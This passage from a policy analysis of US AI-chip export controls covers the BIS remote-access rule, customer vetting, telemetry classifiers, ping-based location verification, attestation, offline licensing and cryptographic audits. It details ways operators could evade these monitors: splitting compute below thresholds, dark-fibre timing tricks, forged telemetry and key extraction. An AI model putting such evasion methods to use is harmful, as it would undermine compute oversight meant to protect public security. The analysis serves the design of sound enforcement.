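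In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finishing the rule.

Meanwhile, BIS began to tie customer checks to chip purchases. In October 2024 it created a pre-approval scheme for foreign data centres, which might have to provide detailed information about their customers, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have gone further by expecting providers, in some cases, to ask whether a customer intended to export the model it was training, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced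 Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The government never enforced that rule and has rescinded it. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance that sellers must find out where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not only where the customer is located, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) current rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments.

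Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is. BIS considers applications case by case.

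"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Reaching the threshold therefore takes about 760 H200s, or about 330 of the faster B200s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

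If a data centre starts to serve such companies above the threshold after its chips arrive, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

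A provider has to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls each large customer, where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, how much computing power the customer gets across linked sites, and whether the work is exempt. It can't escape this duty by refusing to look, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is very likely true, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate ignorance. But a provider that asks the right questions and receives convincing false documents may not have that knowledge.

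By early December 2026, the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, too short a time to measure how customers respond.

### When the provider is honest

An honest provider wants to know who its customers are, so a customer that hides its identity has to keep up a false story for as long as it rents the chips. Front companies are cheap to set up, as the chip-smuggling cases showed, but one that rents several hundred AI chips also needs a plausible reason to want them. If an H200 rents for $2 an hour, 760 of them cost about $13 million a year. A company with no products and two employees would find it hard to explain that spending, and it would also need a source for the money.

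The checks are therefore likely to work well against customers who know the rules but can't afford a convincing disguise, and less well against a large company or a state, which could rent through a real business with staff, revenue and a use for some of the chips. Even where the owners' names are public, ownership can be hard to interpret, as with Megaspeed. No study reports what share of disguised customers a careful provider catches, so d₀ and d₁ from the first section have no measured values here.

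The same $13 million is revenue for the provider, so even an honest provider has a reason not to question the customer closely. A regulator could test this by sending fictitious customers to providers and publishing how many they accept. Providers can know about the test as long as they don't know which applicants are fictitious, so that secret works something like a key.

### When the provider answers to the operator

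Customer records are much weaker evidence when the monitor's target is the provider or someone with power over it. An AI company that owns its data centres has no outside provider to check it. A state-owned cloud company may keep excellent records but show inspectors different ones.

The United States already relies on providers in this position. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for sales of the H200 to China. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), one condition is that recipients vet their own customers to prevent unauthorised parties, particularly those with ties to foreign militaries, from gaining remote access to the chips. A Chinese cloud company would have to keep customers linked to the Chinese military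 off its chips and report truthfully about this to the American government. It may do so, since it wants to buy more chips. But if the Chinese government told it to serve such a customer, its customer files would be very unlikely to show the customer's military links.

A monitor can check whether a provider's invoices account for all the computing time its chips could supply. Suppose that a provider owns 10,000 chips, which gives it 87.6 million chip-hours a year to sell, and that its invoices add up to 60 million. The other 27.6 million equal about 3,150 chips running all year. Those chips may have been idle, or the provider may have used them for work it didn't declare. The monitor can't tell which from the provider's own records, but it might be able to with a power meter, because an idle chip draws far less power than a busy one. The provider could also invent customers to account for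 the missing hours, in which case the monitor would again need outside evidence, which it could get by tracing payments or visiting the supposed customers.

### What bank customers do about a known limit

Even when everyone tells the truth about ownership, a customer can deliberately stay below a published threshold. Banks have more experience of this than cloud companies. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to stay under that figure. This is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986.

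A case from 1996 gives some idea of how much money a reporting threshold can miss. The US Treasury ordered money-transfer firms in the New York area to report cash transfers to Colombia of $750 or more, far below the usual limit. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) later reported that these firms' business with Colombia had fallen by about 30%. Customs officers on the East Coast also seized about four times as much cash as in earlier years. The fall suggests that a large part of the traffic had depended on the higher limit, though some honest customers may also have left to avoid the paperwork. The seizures suggest that some of the money moved to another route.

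Watching for deposits just below the limit produces many false alarms. The inspector general for the US tax agency reviewed a sample of 278 structuring investigations in 2017 and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. Shopkeepers may keep deposits small because their insurance covers only so much cash, or because someone told them that large deposits cause trouble. The sample included only cases that agents had chosen to pursue, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate for bank customers in general. It also doesn't cover split deposits that banks missed.

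The comparison with cloud computing is strongest on how people respond to a threshold they know. On the day the remote-access rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised companies with several data centres to assess whether BIS might count their sites together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary compliance advice, but it shows how quickly a threshold can influence how companies arrange their networks.

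The comparison with splitting deposits is weaker in one respect, because splitting up chips makes them less useful for training. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000. But a customer that wanted 10,000 H200s without crossing the threshold anywhere would have to spread them over 14 unlinked data centres, where they would be less useful for training than in a single cluster. The chips would have to exchange updates over slow connections, and if the sites worked together closely enough, they might count as linked. It isn't clear how closely that would be, and Morrison Foerster lists how linked sites are counted among the issues on which companies should consider sending comments to BIS.

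Other work loses almost nothing when it is split across sites. Copies of a finished model can answer questions at 14 sites as well as at one, and the same goes for generating training data or running many small experiments. The threshold therefore hinders one large training run more than it hinders large-scale inference.

Cloud customers also have less anonymity than people who deposit cash. Far fewer places rent out 700 AI chips than accept a $9,000 deposit, contracts often last for months, and each contract leaves a record of electronic payment. These differences help the monitor only if someone combines the records.

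### Adding up what the customer has split

Banks must add together the cash transactions that one person makes in a day, if they know about them. The remote-access rule is similar in that it treats a subsidiary according to its ultimate parent. Descriptions of the rule leave some doubt about whether a provider must add up computing power for each company separately or for all restricted companies together. Wiley's lawyers write of computing power for "an entity" in the restricted group, while Morrison Foerster's write of "companies". The difference may be only in wording. But if each company has its own allowance, ten customers with separate parents could each use 700 H200s in the same building without a licence.

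Adding up compute use across all accounts with the same owner stops a customer from hiding its total use by splitting work among its subsidiaries. It doesn't work against a front company whose real owner the provider hasn't discovered, because the provider doesn't know that the accounts belong together.

Accounts at different providers are a separate problem, because the operator of each of the 14 data centres in the example may not know about the customer's accounts at the other 13. Providers could send a regulator a list of all customers above a low threshold, such as 100 chips, and the regulator could add up the totals for each parent company. American banks have been able to share suspicions about money laundering with one another since 2001. Cloud companies would object that their customer lists are trade secrets, and providers in other countries might be unwilling or legally unable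 to take part. Even if providers with 90% of the world's rental capacity took part, the lists might achieve little against informed customers, because those with the most to hide would look for space in the other 10%.

Another remedy is to limit total use, measured in chip-hours or operations. A threshold in TPP limits how fast a customer can compute but not for how long. At the speed assumed in the first section, 760 H200s running all year perform nearly 10^25 operations without crossing the threshold. That is about a quarter of the computation that Meta reported for training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. Kimpson and colleagues mention an earlier threshold based on total operations, in Executive Order 14110, which for a time required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold would have been too high to help here, because the customer with 760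 chips would need more than ten years to reach it.

One exception to the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirements let a buyer import up to 26,900,000 TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H200s. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* notes that the limit applied to purchases from all suppliers combined. The limit relied on buyers' honesty, since JD Supra reports that they had to certify their own compliance and notify BIS when they reached it. The government never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how many buyers would have done so.

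A lower threshold makes splitting harder but creates more paperwork for honest customers. If the threshold were 76 H200s instead of 760, the customer that wants 10,000 chips would need 132 data centres.

A regulator can also investigate a random sample of customers below the threshold. If it picks 5% of them each year, and an investigation always uncovers a false owner, a customer behind 14 front companies has a 51% chance of being caught in the first year (1 − 0.95^14). Once investigators find one front company, its payments may lead them to the others. Unlike the threshold, random selection keeps something secret even when the rules are public, because a customer who knows the 5% figure still may not know which accounts the regulator will choose.

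### What is the customer running?

A provider that serves a Chinese shopping company may have to decide whether the company is training a recommender system, which is exempt, or a language model, which isn't. The provider can't tell from names and invoices. It could ask to see the customer's code and data, but many customers would refuse, so researchers have looked for ways to recognise a workload without reading its contents.

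Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used a classifier to identify training from telemetry, the readings a chip takes of its own activity. Kimpson and colleagues describe this telemetry as counters, read once a second, that cover power draw, utilisation, memory and other measures. The classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy on ordinary workloads, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

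Telemetry presumably does better than a facility's power meter at the same sampling rate because it combines several measurements and comes from individual chips.

Even 98.2% accuracy would give a large provider many false alarms. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 jobs are forbidden training and that the classifier is right 98.2% of the time about both kinds of job. It would catch all or nearly all of the 10, but it would also flag about 18 permitted jobs. If disguise cut its detection rate for forbidden training to 43%, the provider would get about 22 alarms, of which four would be real, and miss six violations. Recognising training also wouldn't settle whether the exemption applies, because companies have to train recommender systems too.

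These accuracy figures also hold only if the readings are genuine. A telemetry reading starts at a sensor or counter in the chip and passes through the chip's built-in software (firmware) and usually the server's operating system before it reaches a log. Whoever controls that software can change the reading. A sealed outside meter avoids this problem because the operator can change its readings only by changing the power draw.

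How easily someone can falsify telemetry depends on who controls the server's operating system. If an honest provider controls it and gives customers only an isolated part of the machine, a customer can disguise its work but can't easily alter the provider's readings. But some customers rent whole servers and install their own operating systems, so the provider needs readings that bypass those systems, for example through the separate management processor that many servers contain.

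A dishonest provider can run any workload and send the monitor false readings that look like inference, so it does not need to disguise the workload itself. A better classifier would not help. To rely on telemetry from such a provider, a monitor would need chips that protect the readings from the moment of measurement. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that this requires tamper-resistant data paths and monitoring firmware whose identity the chip can prove, neither of which exists yet.

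## Do mechanisms built into AI chips hold when their design is public?

A chip maker can protect the readings a chip sends to the monitor by giving each chip a private key, which the chip uses to sign its messages and never reveals. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that chip and that nobody changed it. An operator who has read the whole design still can't forge a signature without the private key, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. But the operator owns the chip that contains the key, and could try to extract it.

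### Timing a signal

Ping-based location verification is the simplest use of the key. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this takes. Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 200t km there and back, so the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

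d = 200t/2 = 100t km.

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark that receives it. If a buyer says its chips are in Singapore, a reply to a landmark there within 10 milliseconds would rule out China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China.

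The operator can delay the reply, but this only widens the circle in which the chip could be. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be anywhere within 4,000 km, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators should then assume the worst about where the chip is. This would be unfair to an honest data centre with a congested connection, but the monitor can send many pings and use the fastest reply.

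To make the chip seem closer, the operator needs another device with a copy of the key to sign the random number in its place. A relay without the key would have to forward the number to the chip and wait for the signature, which takes at least as long as contacting the chip directly.

The way monitors convert time to distance can make a chip seem closer than it is. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so many systems assume a typical speed well below 200 km per millisecond, which gives a smaller circle in which the chip could be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that an operator could use "dark fibre", a private cable with no other traffic, to reply consistently faster than expected. Suppose the monitor allows 60 km of distance for each millisecond and the private cable achieves 95. A chip 950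 km away would then reply in 10 milliseconds and seem to be within 600 km.

Dark fibre can't fool a monitor that allows the full 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time, but radio and satellite links can, because radio signals travel at almost 300 km per millisecond. Allowing for them raises the distance limit for a 10-millisecond reply from 1,000 to 1,500 km, which is still too short for a chip in Hainan to pass as one in Singapore. A monitor that makes this allowance can publish its formula without weakening the check, though it has to accept a larger circle of possible locations.

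The monitor must also protect its own equipment. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker who tampers with a landmark's clock could change the measured times, and recommend using many well-guarded landmarks.

Pings locate a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km, while GPS is accurate to about 3 metres in good conditions. But IAPS reports that someone can fake GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Pings are more useful for finding out whether a chip has gone to China because they are hard to fake.

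### What CSET found

Companies that wanted to know where their chips went used to send employees to follow the crates, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes as expensive and open to abuse. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the alternatives in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

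The CSET researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. A video inspection, for example, depends on where the owner points the camera.

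They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This is good evidence that pings are cheap, but a simulation can't supply d₁, the detection rate against informed operators, because nobody has yet observed how smugglers respond to pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra costs could deter some smuggling, but that how much is unknowable.

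The monitor's costs are low. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Two years at the higher figure would cost 1% of what Company-1 allegedly spent on servers in the Super Micro case.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying a Tech Times account of CSET's work, describes the limits of location pings. Pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. They also can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia, every ping would correctly place the chips in Malaysia. Pings help to enforce a ban on shipping chips to China, but the remote-access rule still depends on customer checks.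 Tech Times also reports that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

Pings also can't locate a smuggled chip if its new owner keeps it off the internet. The monitor just gets no reply, as it would from a chip that is broken, in storage or in a data centre with no outside connection. A missing reply therefore counts as evidence only if the rules require owners to account for silent chips and allow inspectors to ask to see them. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case had genuine labels, but they couldn't have answered a ping because they would have had no key.

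### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already sells a partial version of this. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

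On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says that the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. By comparison, Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000 chips. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, a Tom's Hardware article, refers in a headline to a report that cloud companies must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

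Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That leaves out the H100 and H200, though Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated ping-based verification on H100s.

According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence uses server telemetry and communication delays to estimate a GPU's location. The delays are better evidence when the operator knows the method, because an operator that controls the server may be able to change any telemetry the chip hasn't signed.

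The Chip Security Act would make some form of location verification compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with "chip security mechanisms" before export and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Exporters would have 180 days after enactment to comply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill doesn't require a kill switch or geofencing (a function that disables chips outside permitted areas).

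The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. But Foster said they never put this in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm it.

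Whether 180 days is enough depends on whether the chip's architecture has to change or only its firmware. A new chip architecture takes two to three years, but most of the hardware for pings already exists. James Petrie, a hardware security researcher who has worked as a firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that, according to Nvidia's documents, the secret key is on the chip, and that the firmware update probably wouldn't be much work. Transformer reports that IAPS thinks Nvidia could finish the update in as little as six months.

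### The case against tracking chips

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is right and agrees with the limits reported from CSET's work. Hoefer also argues that owners could route pings through proxy servers or turn them off. That objection works against systems that infer location from internet addresses, but not against systems that time the responses, because a detour makes the chip seem further away and a chip that stops responding attracts attention.

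His concern about security is harder to dismiss. Every function that answers messages from outside gives hackers something to attack, and some data centres deliberately have no outside connection. Supporters reply that a ping reveals very little. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that it doesn't show what the chip is doing or even exactly where it is. This is a fair answer about the ping itself, but the firmware that handles it could still contain flaws.

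Hoefer expects honest companies to bear most of the burden while smugglers hide behind shell companies. That objection also applies to customer checks, but somewhat less to pings, because a shell company can fake a lease more easily than it can fake a chip's reply. False alarms would still burden honest owners, and if BIS has as few officers in Asia as it had in 2025, better leads may only add to its backlog.

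John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace's *why would the us location track ai chips* (2025) that a tracking requirement could backfire if the aim is to preserve American leadership in AI. Foreign buyers might distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei, a fear that grew after the Chinese government questioned Nvidia about hidden functions. Customers who switched would also leave the monitoring system, since Huawei's chips wouldn't respond to American pings. For now, the risk is limited because Huawei's chips are lower in quality and in shorter supply.

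### When the chip enforces the rule

A ping shows only that a device holding a certain key is nearby. Attestation, a statement signed by the chip, can also cover the chip's state. When the chip starts, a small piece of permanent code calculates a hash of the firmware, which is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the firmware. The chip signs the hash together with a random number from the monitor, who compares the hash with the approved firmware's hash. Attestation doesn't show that the chip did a particular calculation correctly, which would require a proof about the computation itself.

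If the firmware is trustworthy, the chip can also block operations that would break a rule. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed two such mechanisms in 2024. In one, the "fixed set", chips in a group exchange data at high speed only with each other, and the group has little bandwidth to the outside. This would limit the size of training runs without anyone having to monitor them. O'Gara and colleagues describe both mechanisms and add an adjustable version of the fixed set, in which a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips that may work together.

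The other mechanism is offline licensing. A regulator issues a digital licence for a certain amount of computation, a meter on the chip counts the computation used, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The regulator signs each licence with a private key that never leaves its office, and the chip stores the matching public key to check that licences are genuine. Each licence names one chip and has a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used, so an owner can't copy a licence to another chip or go back to an old one.

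Licensing limits the damage even if nobody notices that a chip has gone missing. At the speed assumed in the first section, a chip performs about 10^21 operations in 30 days. If a licence covers that much, a smuggled chip stops within a month of full use. A training run of 10^25 operations would need about 10,000 licences, and the regulator would almost certainly notice a request for that many.

The meter is a weaker point. Petrie recommends metering clock cycles because they are easy to count and hard to tamper with. But a chip does more operations per cycle in simpler number formats, so a limit on cycles only roughly limits operations.

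*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, is the most ambitious proposal. A separate processor beside the AI chip would check the chip's work against rules that the parties could later update, and a secure enclosure would protect both the chip and the processor from tampering. The processor's design would be open to inspection so that rival states could confirm that it did nothing else.

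All of these mechanisms assume that some part of the chip remains beyond its owner's control:

| Mechanism | What it does | What the owner must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pings | Bounds the chip's location | Read the chip's private key |
| Attestation | Reports the chip's firmware | Read the key, or change the firmware after the check |
| Offline licensing | Stops the chip when its licence runs out | Alter the stored public key, meter or throttle |
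| Fixed set | Limits how many chips train together | Compromise even a few chips to link separate groups |
| Flexible guarantees | Checks work against rules that the parties can update | Open the enclosure without triggering a response |

Offline licensing has an advantage here because the public key on the chip isn't secret, so an owner who reads it learns nothing useful. To defeat the licence, the owner has to change something inside the chip without breaking it. But anyone who stole the regulator's private key could unlock every chip. That key would also be hard to replace, because the chips store the matching public key in memory that nobody can modify. Designers could reduce the problem by storing several public keys and requiring licences from more than one authority.

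The protection a chip needs depends on who owns it. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scale from earlier work by Aarne and others, which runs from owners who spend little on attacks and fear discovery to owners who spend heavily and don't care who finds out. Owners in the middle will spend a great deal but still want to stay hidden. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also argues against treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. It expects companies that want to avoid licence costs to look for mistakes in firmware. Current techniques, such as signed firmware, can in principle deal with these, according to the paper, but a state could afford to attack the silicon.

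### What happened to earlier mechanisms

The Clipper chip is an early example of a government-backed mechanism that the owner had an incentive to defeat. The US government announced it in 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting police with legal authority decrypt them. The National Security Agency kept the encryption algorithm secret, and the chip's packaging made the algorithm hard to extract. Each call started with a block of data that helped police recover the call's key, and the receiving chip would not decrypt the call if the block failed a check.

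In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories reported that the check was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values. A user could use trial and error to find a false block that passed, which took under an hour on average, and then make encrypted calls that the police couldn't open. To discover this, Blaze only had to experiment with a device that contained the chip, without opening the chip or learning its secret algorithm. When the government published the algorithm in 1998, cryptographers found no practical shortcut for breaking it. Secrecy had therefore protected a part that was already strong, while preventing outsiders from checking the whole design for weaknesses.

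Critics of location verification compare it with Clipper because both put a government function in a private device. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Clipper gave the police access to the contents of calls, while a ping gives no access to data. It is more useful as a warning that people can find flaws by testing a device. Blaze found Clipper's flaw with a test device before the chip was in wide use, and owners of AI chips would have far longer to experiment.

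Nvidia's own attempt to restrict its customers took longer to fail completely. In February 2021, it released a graphics card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to leave more cards for gamers. Nvidia said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would keep people from removing the limiter. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit for some users. Mining software restored about 70% of the restricted cards' full mining speed later in 2021, and all of it in May 2022.

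The limiter delayed miners for about 15 months, which had some value, but the final bypass required only a download. The limiter also had to distinguish forbidden work from permitted work on the same chip, a difficulty that AI rules would share. An offline licence that only counts computation avoids this problem, but it restricts honest users too.

Neither case involved an attack on the silicon, but newer research shows how much physical access can help an attacker. In 2025, the WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks used equipment costing about $50 to $1,000 to get past the protection of data or signing keys in server processors, and TEE.fail also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, share MIRI's concern that an owner could extract a chip's key. They think laboratory instruments such as focused ion beams,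 which can cut and rewire a chip, could potentially extract it from the system that supplies Nvidia's attestation keys.

None of these cases tested a chip designed to resist a state that owns it, but they suggest that a monitor should not assume today's chips could resist such an owner.

### Keeping one break from becoming a class break

If a mechanism fails, how much the monitor loses depends on whether the operator can easily repeat the attack on other chips. One piece of software defeated the mining limiter on any number of cards, which is known as a class break. If each chip has its own key, the attacker has to work on each chip separately.

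An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an attack costs $5 million to develop and the operator wants to use it on 10,000 chips, each worth about $34,000. If the attack is a class break, it adds $500 to the cost of each chip, or 1.5%. If the operator must also spend $10,000 in a laboratory extracting each chip's key, the extra cost is $10,500 per chip, or 31%. At ten chips a day, the extraction would also take nearly three years.

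A smuggler also needs the chip to work after the attack, because the plan is to run it in China while using the copied key to answer pings in Malaysia. If extraction destroyed half the chips, each working one would require two chips and two extractions, at a total cost of about $88,000, not counting the cost of developing the attack.

Separate keys give the fixed set less protection. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator could train across supposedly separate groups of chips by compromising only a few chips to pass results between the groups. At $10,000 per chip, the laboratory work to compromise 20 chips would cost $200,000, even if the groups contained 10,000 chips in total.

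In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes making each chip harder to alter by building in thousands of independent "security blocks". Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. If an owner rewired one block, the other 9,999 would still work. But if all the blocks share a design, a logical flaw like Clipper's short check could let an owner defeat every block on every chip. The blocks would also take years to arrive because they require a new chip.

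*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes an earlier design that needs only a firmware update and could work within a year on chips with three fairly common security features. The chips must verify their firmware, refuse to go back to an older version of it, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. This design would be available sooner and covers existing chips, but Petrie considers the security blocks significantly more secure.

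Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. These differences affect the order in which parts of the chip finish a race to update a shared counter, and that order can serve as a fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, the monitor records its fingerprint for each of many random starting numbers. Later, the monitor asks the chip for the fingerprint for a number it hasn't used before. In a test on 24 H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two runs identified it every time.

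The method has no key to steal, but it can't yet measure distance. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who made it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of distance. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the method fails if an owner can speed it up or simulate the chip quickly enough, and say it needs several rounds of testing by people trying to defeat it. They also don't know whether the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages or changes temperature.

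Another approach is to accept that some owners will open their chips and try to catch them afterwards. Opening a chip in tamper-evident packaging leaves damage that an inspector can notice quickly. If an owner has opened 500 of its 10,000 chips, an inspector who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Inspection deters owners only while they care about being caught, and it requires access to the building.

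A tamper-responsive enclosure acts without waiting for an inspector, for example by deleting the chip's keys when a sensor detects an intrusion. Commercial security modules already do this, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) explains that AI chips are harder to enclose because cooling and very fast data connections have to pass through the shell. False alarms could also be expensive. If 10,000 enclosures each had one false alarm every ten years, a data centre would lose the use of nearly three chips a day until someone restored their keys. If the response destroyed the chips, the loss would be about $34 million a year.

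Once a monitor discovers that a key has been stolen, it can revoke the key, meaning it stops accepting the key's signatures and treats the chip as missing. This is easy for a few chips. But the monitor has to discover the theft first, and a good copy answers every ping correctly while the real chip stays offline. Random visits to the declared site could expose the copy, because the inspector would find a different device in the chip's place. This is a practical reason to combine pings with physical inspections, as CSET recommends.

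Revocation also works badly after a class break. If every chip of one design has the same flaw, the monitor can no longer trust any of them, including those of honest owners. The monitor may be able to fix a firmware flaw with an update, if owners install it. If the flaw is in the silicon, the monitor would have to either inspect all the affected chips or accept reports that could have been forged.

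MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* avoids relying on the chip in this way. Its design works with existing hardware and doesn't rely solely on signing keys, fingerprints or seals to protect against counterfeits and tampering. Guards, access controls and inspections ensure that the equipment is installed and wired correctly, without anyone having to examine the silicon. An operator therefore gains much less by extracting a key. However, the monitor needs lasting access to the building, which self-reporting chips were supposed to make unnecessary.

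## What can cryptographic proofs establish about computation, and what can they not?

The chip mechanisms in the previous section depend on secrets stored in hardware that the operator owns. Alternatively, the monitor can make the operator commit to an account of its work before randomly choosing which parts to check. The main secret is then the monitor's choice, which the operator can't extract from a chip because the monitor hasn't made it yet.

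### Committing to a record

A cryptographic commitment lets the monitor detect whether the operator has changed its account. The operator adds a long random number to a record, calculates a hash of the two together and sends the monitor only the hash. The hash reveals nothing useful about the record, because nobody can test guesses against it without the random number. To open the commitment later, the operator hands over the record and the number, and the monitor recalculates the hash to check that it matches. To substitute a different record, the operator would need one that gives the same hash, which is infeasible to find with a modern hash function.

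One hash can cover a whole log. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. For a million records this takes 20 rounds, and the operator can prove that a record was in the log by revealing the record and 20 hashes.

In the basic protocol, the operator divides its work into segments, such as answers to single requests, and commits to the inputs, model and output of each. The monitor picks segments at random only after the operator has committed. The operator then opens the commitments for those segments on hardware that both sides trust, and the hardware re-executes the segments.

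If a fraction f of the segments is false, a random segment is honest with probability 1 − f, and n random segments are all honest with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1% and n = 300, this gives the 95% in the first section's example. To keep P at 95% for other small values of f, the monitor needs about 3/f checks, or 3,000 for f = 0.1%. The size of the log doesn't appear in the formula, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one.

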